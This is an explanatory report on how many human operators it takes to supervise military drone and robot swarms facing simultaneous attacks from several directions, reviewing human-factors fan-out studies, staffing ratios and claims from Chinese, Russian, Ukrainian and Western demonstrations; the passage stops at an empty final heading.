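# How many people it takes to supervise a robot swarm under attack from several directions

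## The question and the terms it uses

How many people it takes to supervise a swarm of robots is a question in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Drones have so far needed more than one person per aircraft. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) puts the crew of a Predator or a Shadow, two American military drones of the time, at two people. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, in The Straits Times, even a small drone takes up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. Armed forces want to reverse that ratio, and software already lets one person send orders to dozens of vehicles. There is much less evidence on whether the same person could also make sense of an attack from several directions at once and decide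 in time how to respond.

Suppose a company of soldiers is guarding a supply depot with 48 robots, some flying and some on wheels, all controlled from a sergeant's tablet. Within a minute, small drones approach from the north, faster ones from the east, a ground vehicle from the south, and something that may only be a decoy from the west. The soldiers have to steer the robots, work out what is coming and which part of it matters most, and decide whether to fire. If the sergeant has to do all of this alone, the sergeant's attention will limit the defense more than the number of robots the tablet can control.

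Around Kyiv, different people do these jobs. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* describes how radar stations track Russian drones and pass the information to command posts, which send orders to each unit. One unit is a truck with a heavy machine gun and three soldiers: a gunner, a commander who also works the observation equipment, and a third who covers them with a rifle. Each crew may fire only within its own sector. The gunner says he has about five seconds to engage a drone.

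The depot is invented, but armies prepare for attacks like this one. In June 2024 the US Army tested counter-drone equipment at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Testers sent more than 40 target drones towards a defended area in each session, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration*. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on JCO Industry Day Demo #5*, an official said the swarm had 50 or more drones of different speeds and sizes, coming "from all angles, really". (Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* (2024) reports up to 50 drones and eight defensive systems; the Army counts nine systems.) The official said no single weapon could beat such a swarm, so the defence needed layers of jammers, guns, rockets and interceptor drones. These layers also give whoever is in charge more options to choose between.

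A limited search found no published trial that varied the number of operators facing a simultaneous attack from several directions. In the nearest study, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) compared one experienced operator with teams of two, three and four. The operators watched a building and reported the vehicles that came and went. Any estimate for the depot therefore has to combine quantities that researchers measured separately, often using the same word for different things.

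### Terms

An operator is a person who supervises vehicles or makes decisions about them. Maintainers and safety staff are support crew and need to be counted separately. The six people in the Straits Times figure include both operators and support crew, which is one reason not to compare it with the Predator's crew of two.

In this report, a controller is the device or software that carries orders to the vehicles, never a person. Some drone research uses the word for the operator, but soldiers mostly use it for the equipment. Military.com, in *Army: Individual Soldiers Will One Day Control Swarms of Robots* (2018), reported on a "common controller" that would work with any model of air or ground robot, so that a soldier would have to learn only one system.

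The current American version is more ambitious. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced a prize of up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Its *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into orders that machines can carry out. By 19 November the department was reporting progress towards one operator directing a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators considered whether each entry lightened the operator's workload. The department will publish the results only when the competition ends, so "one operator"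 is still the programme's goal rather than a public finding.

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed, instead of steering them by hand. The operator interacts with a computer from time to time, while the computer controls the vehicle continuously. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a system for one operator and three to six vehicles. The operator asks for a camera on the target, for example, rather than telling the robot to drive ten metres north-east and turn to face south-east.

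A swarm is a set of many vehicles that coordinate among themselves and can take orders as a single unit. The coordination may be very simple. The Straits Times describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wings come in different colours. The red drone might take the most important target and the orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange drone takes over its target. A drone that merely loses sight of the one ahead may also move up out of turn, and its followers then move up with it. At the more advanced end of the range, one person directed about 130 air and ground robots in an American research programme. The company's lead on the project told Popular Science, in *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, that the operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals". A group is a part of a swarm that carries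 out one task together, such as the dozen robots that watch the depot's eastern fence.

An axis is a direction of attack that needs its own assessment. The need for a separate assessment matters more than the exact direction. Two flights of identical drones a few degrees apart, heading for the same gate, may need only one assessment and so make one axis. A drone and a truck on nearly the same bearing probably make two. A multi-axis attack comes along two or more axes whose decisions fall due at about the same time. Four raids from four sides at hourly intervals would not be a multi-axis attack, because the sergeant could finish with each before the next. Attackers want the decisions to overlap. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a saturation attack as drones arriving from several directions and in several waves, so that defenders cannot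 keep up. The system, called Atlas, supposedly manages up to 96 drones from one command vehicle. All of this comes from Chinese state media and affiliated experts and has not been independently verified.

### Three loops, and the one that stays with people

Cummings and colleagues describe running a drone as three control loops, one inside another. A control loop is a cycle of checking how things stand, comparing that with how they should be, and correcting the difference.

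The innermost loop is flight, which means correcting the aircraft many times a minute to keep it stable and pointing the right way despite gusts and aerodynamic constraints. The next loop is navigation, which covers the route, the arrival time, and the threat areas and no-fly zones to avoid. The outermost loop is managing the mission and the payload (the cameras, sensors or weapons on board), where someone monitors the sensor data and decides how to respond. The vehicle's health (fuel, engine, radio link) also has to be checked throughout, and a busy person tends to leave this until last.

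Because the loops are nested, an operator has to attend to the inner ones first. A drone must stay in the air to follow a route, and it must be in the right place to film anything useful. Someone who must fly by hand has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous Predator crashes on violations of this order of priority.

This is why it is appealing to automate the loops in order, starting with the innermost. All the multi-drone studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed were simulations in which an autopilot handled flight, and the number of vehicles per operator tended to rise as software took over navigation as well. Flight and navigation suit software because somebody can state the aim beforehand as a height, a course, a place and a time. In the mission loop, the aim itself is in question. Somebody has to judge whether the thing in the west is a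 decoy, or whether the eastern robots should leave their fence to help in the north. Cummings and colleagues wrote that such decisions take judgement, experience and abstract reasoning, which automation in general cannot supply.

Automating the inner loops also changes what the operator's workload depends on. Steering work grows with the number of robots. Once software does the steering, most of the remaining work grows with the number of separate situations someone has to understand, and in an attack the enemy strongly influences that number.

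Porat and colleagues found this problem with only three drones. Ten experienced military operators each used two drones to guard a building and follow any suspicious car that left it, and the third to scan a shoreline. Navigation was highly automated. Each four-minute scenario contained eight events. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end, and the difficulty was taking in three separate scenes at once. The test was small and used the software of its day, and better displays might have helped some of the seven finish. Still, no two events happened at the same time, so the operators had an easier task than the sergeant would.

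The claim that automation cannot do the outer loop dates from 2007 and should carry somewhat less weight now. The Straits Times reports that the Ukrainian firm Swarmer has fielded a set of one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator, who uses the scout to find a target that the bombers then attack automatically. In the Atlas footage, the software supposedly picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets. Software is clearly taking over parts of the mission loop. People still do the rest, partly because the technology is limited and partly because of a choice about who should have the authority to fire.

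### Two cases under one question

The sergeant's robots might be there to defend the depot, or they might be doing another job when the attack comes. People who ask how many operators a swarm needs often don't distinguish between these two cases.

In the first case the swarm is the weapon. The US military's Africa Command tested such a system in 2026 under the name Curtain Call, which is meant to quickly put a wall of drones in front of incoming ones. DroneXL (2026) reports that over five days the system faced both a lone drone and a coordinated strike by several. According to the command, the system spotted the incoming drones, followed their movements and almost immediately cued other drones to defend against them. It released no confirmed count of interceptions, so the test supports a claim about tracking and cueing but doesn't show whether the defence succeeded. This case is convenient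 for the operator because the threat and the robots appear in the same picture, and an order to the swarm is also the response to the attack.

In the second case the 48 robots are doing something else, for example searching a village three kilometres away. The sergeant then has to switch attention between the search and the attack on the depot. Porat and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that this kind of switching disorients people, adds to their workload, and makes their responses slower and less accurate. The sergeant can leave the search to run by itself for a while, hand it to someone else, or call it off. How many people the unit needs depends on which of these it can accept. If the search can pause, one operator may be enough for the robots, and the defence of the depot becomes a separate staffing problem. If it can't pause, the unit needs at least one more person, however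 capable the tablet is.

### What an answer has to state

A number such as "one operator for 20 drones" is close to useless without at least the task, the degree of automation, the decision window, the acceptable error and the duration.

The first term to define is the task, because the number of people needed depends so heavily on it. In the experiments by Porat and colleagues, one experienced operator could monitor the health of about 15 drones, but could manage the missions and cameras of at most three. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examined how an operator is affected when a swarm grows or shrinks, but it covered only monitoring, as noted in its conclusion. In practice, software can do most of the monitoring, while assigning tasks and dealing with novel problems, such as an attack from four sides, would take up more of the operator's time. The surroundings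 are also part of the task. A researcher on a NASA-funded project told Urban Air Mobility News that the ratio of operators to aircraft depends on the number of aircraft, the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the role the human plays.

Cummings and colleagues found that the maximum number of vehicles per operator ranged from one to twelve in the studies they reviewed. They warned against comparing these figures directly, because the studies defined control differently and used different levels of automation. They add that the real number will also depend on the system's reliability, its communications bandwidth, the mission's complexity and tempo, and the operator's training.

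The decision window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a decision about it is useful. Robots on a search can often wait a minute for the next instruction, while the gunner outside Kyiv has five seconds. Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can keep working at an acceptable level. A fan-out figure may be sound for a search and still be no guide to defence, because the decision window is so much shorter.

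Acceptable error is the term researchers most often leave vague. In most of the studies in the 2007 review, an expert watched the operators and judged that they were doing well enough. One team instead assigned penalties to fuel use, missed targets and delays in a simulated mission with armed drones. Its model predicted the best result with between two and four vehicles per operator, and a sharp drop in performance beyond about five. The model therefore gave two defensible answers to how many vehicles one person can control, depending on whether the goal was the best result or the most vehicles with tolerable performance. For the depot, someone has to specify how many drones may get through and how many friendly aircraft the defenders may hit by mistake.

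Duration is easy to forget because experiments are short. The three-drone scenarios lasted four minutes. In another test by Porat and colleagues, operators who checked the health of five drones against a paper list called the work exhausting after less than an hour. Around Kyiv, waves of jet-powered drones now arrive day and night between the larger assaults, and a staffing figure for a defence like that has to include the people who relieve a tired crew.

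## What a ratio of operators to vehicles counts

Most military drones and robots still need at least one person each, and many need more. According to The Straits Times, a Predator or a Shadow takes two people, and a small drone takes up to six, including its support crew. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) cites Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of new equipment and methods for the US Army's ground combat units. He said the ratio for ground robots was in some cases "two Soldiers to one robot", and that the Army wanted one soldier to control many robots. In an earlier DefenseScoop article, *'The simpler, the better'*, an Army engineering director described a nearer goal of having one operator control two robots.

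In July 2024, a platoon from a cavalry unit went on reconnaissance and security missions with four robotic combat vehicles, which soldiers directed from two control vehicles. According to the head of the Army's Armor School, the platoon needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and to operate across different radio networks. The unit took three to its next big exercise that September, which reduced the ratio from two robots per control vehicle to one and a third. Even with only a driver and one operator in each control vehicle, that would make six soldiers for four robots.

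### Four ways to count the same swarm

The ratio for a Predator is half an aircraft per person, so a system with 96 drones per person looks like a nearly two-hundredfold gain. Some of that gain may be real, but some comes from counting different things.

In "one operator, N drones", N can be the number of drones launched, the number in flight, the number carrying out a task, or the number that each get a separate decision from the operator. Suppose the sergeant at the depot sends out all 48 robots at the start of a watch. An hour later, 12 are charging or broken, so 36 are running. Of those, 12 are waiting for orders and 24 have tasks. One group of the 24 is watching the eastern fence and the other is searching the road to the north, each under a single order from the sergeant. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise one operator for 48, 36 or 24 robots, although the sergeant has made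 only two decisions, each for a whole group rather than an individual robot.

The number of decisions matters most for staffing because each one takes up the sergeant's time. When the attack begins, that number may rise from two to six within a minute while the number of robots stays at 48. Makers rarely publish the number of decisions, although some of their demonstrations allow a guess.

### China's 96 drones, and its 200

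The figure of 96 is for Atlas, the Chinese system with a single command vehicle. *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a demonstration at a test range. It reports that the system scouted three targets, launched a swarm and hit the target it had identified as the command vehicle.

CCTV says one operator can control up to 96 drones, but doesn't say how many flew that day. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, so two carry exactly 96. The figure may therefore describe how many drones two launch vehicles can hold as much as how many one person can handle.

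The video shows an operator at work, but the software chose which of three vehicles to attack, the only choice CCTV describes. The operator may have decided only whether to go ahead. CCTV mentions no jamming or air defences, so nobody seems to have opposed the drones.

No independent observer has confirmed the figure either. In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an analysis for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, Hosford (2026) treats it as a claim by the maker, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry make it somewhat more credible. But those claims are unchecked too, so they add little support, and he suspects that one of the companies he names is looking for army contracts. He also quotes the engineers' claim that the drones can finish a mission with no signal at all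 and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". If that is true, the operator isn't supervising 96 drones during the strike in any useful sense. The launchers and software would limit the number of drones, and the figure would be little evidence of how many one person can supervise.

On 20 January 2026, two months before the Atlas footage, China's CCTV claimed an even larger number. It showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and stated that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch 14* (2026). DroneXL (2026) adds that several vehicles launched the 200 drones at the same time, and calls the test a technical milestone that American systems have not publicly matched. The test may well be a milestone for launching and coordinating drones, but it is weak evidence about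 staffing, because 200 is the number of drones launched and the source is again state television.

### Russia's ten, and Ukraine's three

Rostec, the Russian state corporation that owns much of the country's arms industry, claims fewer drones per operator. It has tested a system in which one operator controls up to ten attack drones, according to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, so this figure also comes from a side with reason to promote it. The first drone to find a target sends the information to the others, and they all strike together. The developers say an onboard neural network can also, without the operator, set the order of attack and choose which drone will check the damage.

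Ten drones that attack one target together need one decision about that target, and perhaps none about how they coordinate with each other. Sputnik's account does not specify whether the operator has to confirm the target before the strike, and it describes no opposition in the test. The claim that such a swarm could overwhelm advanced air defences is about what it might do in future.

The only figure here from combat comes from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, and it is much smaller. Its set of one scout and two bombers reportedly had its first success in September 2025. All three drones had a task, but only the scout needed continuing attention, because the bombers attack automatically. It isn't known whether the Russians jammed the drones or shot at them. The Straits Times relayed a report of the success without naming anyone who had checked it.

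Swarmer also says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but the figure comes without a number of operators, so "one operator for 25 drones" would be a guess. The tests may also be more recent than the first success in combat, so the drop from 25 to three doesn't show the effect of facing an enemy.

The numbers in Ukraine are small partly because of radio. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because it is hard to scale up the mesh networks in which drones share data by passing on each other's messages. If the analysts are right, the number of drones per operator in Ukraine currently depends more on the network than on the operator, and it could rise even if nobody learns more about how many drones a person can supervise.

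In Pasika, another Ukrainian system, a drone can be in flight without having an operator's decision to carry out. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there until the operator picks out targets and tells them to strike. The operator can leave them alone while they circle. In the Straits Times article, which comes from The Economist, a National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud calls Pasika very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. This is better evidence than a promotional video because Samosud uses the system rather than manufactures it. But it is one person's judgement, and Samosud gives no ratio of operators to drones.

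Some reports give the number of drones but not the number of people controlling them. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 that used 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. The drone count alone doesn't show how many drones each person controlled, since 400 operators with one drone each would have produced the same number.

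### Smaller Western demonstrations

Saab, a Swedish company, built the control software for a surveillance swarm that Sweden's defence minister announced in January 2025. A Saab spokesperson told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, that a single operator can assign tasks to "one or more swarms", such as from a mobile phone. The demonstration video shows ten quadcopters taking off and sending back pictures from above snowy forests, with nobody opposing them. Both the video and the statement come from the project's own side. "One or more swarms" sets no upper limit on the number of drones, but it does describe the operator's work accurately, since the operator has to deal with a number of swarms and a number of tasks.

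The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system called SwarmMaster, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Thales aims to let a single operator control the swarm, but it has not yet publicly demonstrated a ratio to compare with the others.

Two American demonstrations had only four vehicles each, but more is known about what the operator did. In the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, in January 2026, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives two accounts of it. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, said that one person designated the targets and left the details to the software. If Auterion's account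 is right, the operator made up to three target decisions for four drones, or close to one per drone. Atlas has far more drones per operator, but this operator may have made more decisions than the one in the Chinese video.

The other demonstration was at Fort Knox in October 2026, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four ground robots. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, an operator received a tip about a simulated threat, along with satellite images, and sent the robots to look. One scouted ahead while the other three waited. They drove and searched on their own, but a person had to approve any shot. Three of the robots also carried a small drone. If those drones had flown, the ratio would have gone from one operator for four vehicles to one for seven, with the same number of targets.

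### The Pentagon's contest for one operator

The most ambitious public attempt to increase the number of vehicles per operator is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a contest worth up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit launched it on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for autonomous weapons. Companies had until 25 January to enter. Those selected had to be ready to start the first round of tests within ten days of being notified, with harder rounds to follow over the next six months, Breaking Defense reports. Companies that fail to complete a round drop out, and none can join after the first. Those that do well can move straight to contracts for producing the software at scale.

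SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). OpenAI is a partner of two defence companies in the contest. Its technology would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

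The guidance for companies gives examples of orders that the software must understand. One is to place craft 1 to 5 in a diagonal line. The operator can move five vehicles with this one sentence, and moving 50 would hardly take longer. Another tells vehicles to hold their position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That order is just as short, but it postpones a decision. If the sergeant gave it to all 48 robots and threats then crossed the line in the north and the east at the same time, the robots would have to act on their own or ask for instructions on both sides. A contest that measured only how quickly people give orders would not count these later decisions.

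The organisers seem to be aware of the problem. The director of the Autonomous Warfare Group said at the launch that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance also requires the software to keep working when the radio link comes and goes, and to show operators which vehicles they can actually reach, so that they don't make "false assumptions of control". A drone cut off by jamming still counts as in flight and may still be carrying out its task, but the operator can't change its orders. The number of vehicles an operator can reach may therefore be lower than any number in an advertisement.

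Evaluators tested the entries live, according to ExecutiveGov. They considered the operator's workload, how well the software scaled up, and whether it worked with different kinds of vehicle. The Pentagon's announcement of 19 November 2026, carried by Newsroom America, gives no number of vehicles and no measure of workload. Without those figures, a claim of a lighter workload could mean that an operator found four drones easier than before, or that 40 drones had become bearable. The six months in the original plan had passed by then, but the Pentagon had not published any results, and a news search found none after that date.

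### The people behind the operator

Nearly all of these ratios leave out the support crew. CCTV says that Atlas includes a support vehicle, and SlashGear says it handles logistics and maintenance during longer operations. A full set of 96 drones would need two launch vehicles, a command vehicle and at least one support vehicle. Even with only one person in each, that is four people, and reloading the launchers would probably take more. "One operator" could still be correct, since the others don't control the drones, but an army that planned on one person per 96 drones would have too few people to run the system.

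Small drones need a lot of this hidden work because their batteries run down so fast. Gosselin-Malo puts the flight time of typical swarm drones at around 30 minutes. If the sergeant wants 24 drones in the air at all times, there will be about 48 landings an hour. If someone needs five minutes to bring in each drone, change its battery and send it up again, those landings take 240 minutes of work, or the full time of four people. Four drones are also on the ground at any moment, so the unit needs 28 drones to keep 24 flying.

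The sergeant and the four battery handlers make five people for 24 drones. There are still 24 vehicles per operator, but only 4.8 per person. Keeping watch day and night in eight-hour shifts takes 15 people, or one for every 1.6 drones in the air. That count leaves out repair crews, truck drivers and cover for days off.

The five minutes is an assumption. Drones that fly once and explode need no new batteries, although somebody has to prepare and load them. For other drones, a machine that changed batteries could replace most of the handlers, so automation could shrink the support crew as well as the number of operators. But these reductions are separate. Software that lets the sergeant command twice as many drones also doubles the work of changing batteries if twice as many fly.

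The table below keeps the two counts apart. "Unknown" means that the accounts above give no figure.

| System | Vehicles per operator | What that number counts | People per deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator or Shadow | 0.5 | Aircraft in flight | 2 operators, plus an unknown support crew |
| Small drone in ordinary use | Usually no more than 1 | Drones in flight | Up to 6, including support crew |
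| US Army ground robots, in some cases | 0.5 | Robots in use | 2 soldiers per robot; support crew unknown |
| US Army platoon with four robots | Unknown | Robots in use | The crews of 3 control vehicles; support crew unknown |
| Atlas (China) | Up to 96, claimed | The most drones one operator can control, equal to two full launch vehicles | Unknown; at least 4 vehicles need crews |
| Military university test (China) | More than 200, claimed | Drones launched | Unknown; several launch vehicles |
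| Rostec (Russia) | Up to 10, claimed | Drones that can attack one target together | Unknown |
| Swarmer in combat (Ukraine) | 3 | Drones with a task | 1 operator; support crew unknown |
| Swarmer in tests (Ukraine) | Unknown; swarms of up to 25 | Drones in the swarm | Unknown |
| Saab (Sweden) | "One or more swarms"; 10 drones in the video | Drones in flight | Unknown |
| Swarm Forge (US) | 4 | Drones in one attack on three targets | 1 operator; support crew unknown |
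| DARPA at Fort Knox (US) | 4, or 7 with the drones on board | Robots with a task | 1 operator; support crew unknown |

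## How many vehicles one person can attend to in turn

A claim of "one operator for ten drones" doesn't establish whether the operator can attend to all ten before something goes wrong with one. Researchers usually use two durations to estimate an operator's fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reasoned that a more autonomous robot leaves its operator more time for other robots.

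### Five robots in 150 seconds

Suppose that on a quiet day the sergeant has some robots out searching, each under its own orders. Each robot needs 30 seconds of the sergeant's attention and then works by itself for 120 seconds (both durations are invented). The sergeant finishes with robot 1 at 30 seconds, robot 2 at 60, robot 3 at 90, robot 4 at 120 and robot 5 at 150. By then robot 1 has been alone for 120 seconds and needs attention again.

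Five robots therefore fill the sergeant's time completely, and none of them has to wait. A sixth would stretch the round to 180 seconds, and every robot would then wait 30 seconds in each round. In general, a robot's cycle lasts for its neglect time plus its interaction time, and the operator has to be there only for the interaction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

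In the example, that is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 robots. The 1 is the robot the sergeant is dealing with, and the 4 are the robots that can manage alone meanwhile.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as the share of the user's attention that goes into instructing it. Each of the sergeant's robots needs 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20%, so five robots take up all of the sergeant's attention.

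*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, which divides a robot's activity time, meaning the time it does useful work after a command, by the interaction time. The two formulas give different results when a robot stops work while somebody instructs it. If the sergeant's robots keep working during the 30 seconds, their activity time is 150 seconds and both formulas give 5. If they stop, their activity time is only 120 seconds and Olsen and Wood's formula gives 4, because one of the five robots the sergeant is looking after is always standing still.

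### Robots that have to wait

The sergeant in this example never overlooks a robot, and no two robots ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (the "controller" of the title is the operator), added the delays that occur when people are less perfect. A vehicle may have to queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their formula adds both waits to the interaction time:

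fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An operator who turns to a vehicle also needs a moment to remember what the vehicle was doing and see what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count that moment as part of the interaction time, so adding it to the waiting time would count it twice. They couldn't measure it separately because their software recorded when people clicked on a vehicle but not when they understood its situation.

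If the sergeant's robots wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out is 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. If an attack then cuts the time a route stays safe from two minutes to 30 seconds, the neglect time also falls to 30 seconds, and the fan-out drops to 30 ÷ 60 + 1 = 1.5. The sergeant can keep one robot at an acceptable level all the time and a second about half the time. Even if no robot ever had to wait, the sergeant could manage only two.

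The formula works better when robot 2 waits because the sergeant hasn't noticed it, since those 30 seconds are otherwise unaccounted for. If the sergeant is instead busy with robot 1, the formula counts the 30 seconds twice, because they are already part of robot 1's interaction time. The wait also depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is supposed to find, so a waiting time measured with four vehicles may be far too short for ten.

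Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Most also had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, and all had to answer questions from a simulated superior. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

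Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When the operator hadn't noticed a problem, the wait averaged 264 seconds, although these waits varied enormously. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The 36% fall came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version marked busy periods in advance and suggested how to spread the work. Operators who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones in trouble, and they didn't control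 their four drones effectively. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between them is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that most of the delay came from unnoticed problems, because this held in both sessions and the share of delay they caused didn't differ significantly between versions.

### From fewer than one robot to nine

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. The user dragged a marker to where each robot should go. At first the researchers paid students to do this individually, but some took the money without trying very hard. The researchers then held races with cash prizes, eight people at a time. Each person had 18 robots, more than Olsen and Wood thought anyone could use. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

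There were three kinds of robot. The simple one stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing one bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal. The planning one planned a path around any obstacles within range of its sensors.

| Maze | Simple robots | Bouncing robots | Planning robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle density of 22% | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| Obstacle density of 35% | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
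| Obstacle density of 35%, on a smaller display that needed scrolling | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

Better robots made the biggest difference, but the surroundings, the display and the robots' speed also mattered. People kept nine planning robots moving in the open maze, but only four in the cluttered one with the smaller display. When Olsen and Wood made the simple robots three times as fast, the fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. Cummings and Mitchell's formula can't give a result below one, however short the neglect time is, because of its "+ 1". The sergeant's 1.5 under attack may therefore be too high.

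Olsen and Wood first planned to find fan-out by adding robots until overall results stopped improving. They explained this plateau with a sketch of a curve that levels off, but they didn't measure the curve because that would have taken too many runs. Their experiments therefore don't establish a limit at eight robots or at any other number.

They also couldn't time the interactions directly, since much of an interaction happens in the user's head. Instead, they divided the activity time by the fan-out and called the result interaction effort. In the first two sets of races it was about 3 for all three kinds of robot, with no significant differences, and they took this as support for the formula. That support is limited because, with fan-out measured as the average number of active robots, interaction effort is just the average time between commands. People gave orders at much the same pace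 whichever robots they had, which fits the formula but doesn't show how long a robot really needed their attention.

### When twelve search robots do worse than eight

Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had people look for victims in a realistic urban search and rescue simulation with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Overall performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. As the team grew, workload rose and each robot contributed less. The researchers concluded that a person can directly control at most 8 to 12 robots, but their results show only that the best number lay somewhere between four and twelve, because they tested only those three team sizes.

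To find out what was overloading people, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, divided participants into three groups. One group only sent the robots out to explore, another only worked the cameras on robots that followed set paths, and the third did both. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, report that with 12 robots the people who did both explored about as much ground as those who only explored, but found only half as many victims as those who only worked the cameras. They seem to have kept up the steering and let the searching suffer, and Wang and colleagues recommend that software take over navigation and leave people to identify the targets. The three papers share a task, team sizes and several authors, so they amount to one line of evidence.

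In an Army experiment reported in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people looked for insurgents and roadside bombs with four or eight simulated ground robots. They found significantly fewer targets with eight robots than with four, and their workload was higher. A software assistant that planned routes cut mission time by about 13%, but didn't significantly change how well people detected targets.

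Doubling a team from four robots to eight improved operators' performance in one laboratory and worsened it in another. The effect may depend on what the extra robots add. In the rescue simulation, more robots could open up more ground, where there were more victims to find. If extra robots mainly add camera pictures to watch, the operator has more chances to look at the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' result also suggests that automated navigation has limits, since better routes didn't help people spot what the cameras showed.

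### Sixteen missiles, and how busy is too busy

Missiles already fly themselves, so their operators don't have to steer. Cummings describes a two-screen simulation in which the operator follows Tomahawk cruise missiles on a map and redirects them as the battle changes. In an experiment with this kind of task, 42 members of the US Navy supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. They had to redirect missiles already in the air to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, their results were significantly worse on three measures, and so was their awareness of the situation. Air traffic controllers' performance declines in a similar way when one person handles 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

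The missile experiment also suggested that how busy operators are may be a better warning sign than how many vehicles they have. Performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that point to the same threshold. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who simulated several operators working together, also found signs that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

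The simple formula's answer of five robots would keep a sergeant busy 100% of the time. Three robots would take up 60% of the sergeant's time and four would take up 80%, so a 70% limit lowers the answer to three. Allowing for 30 seconds of waiting also gives three. A planner shouldn't automatically apply both corrections, because they may partly overlap: busy people probably do worse in part because they notice problems late.

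### NASA's four aircraft

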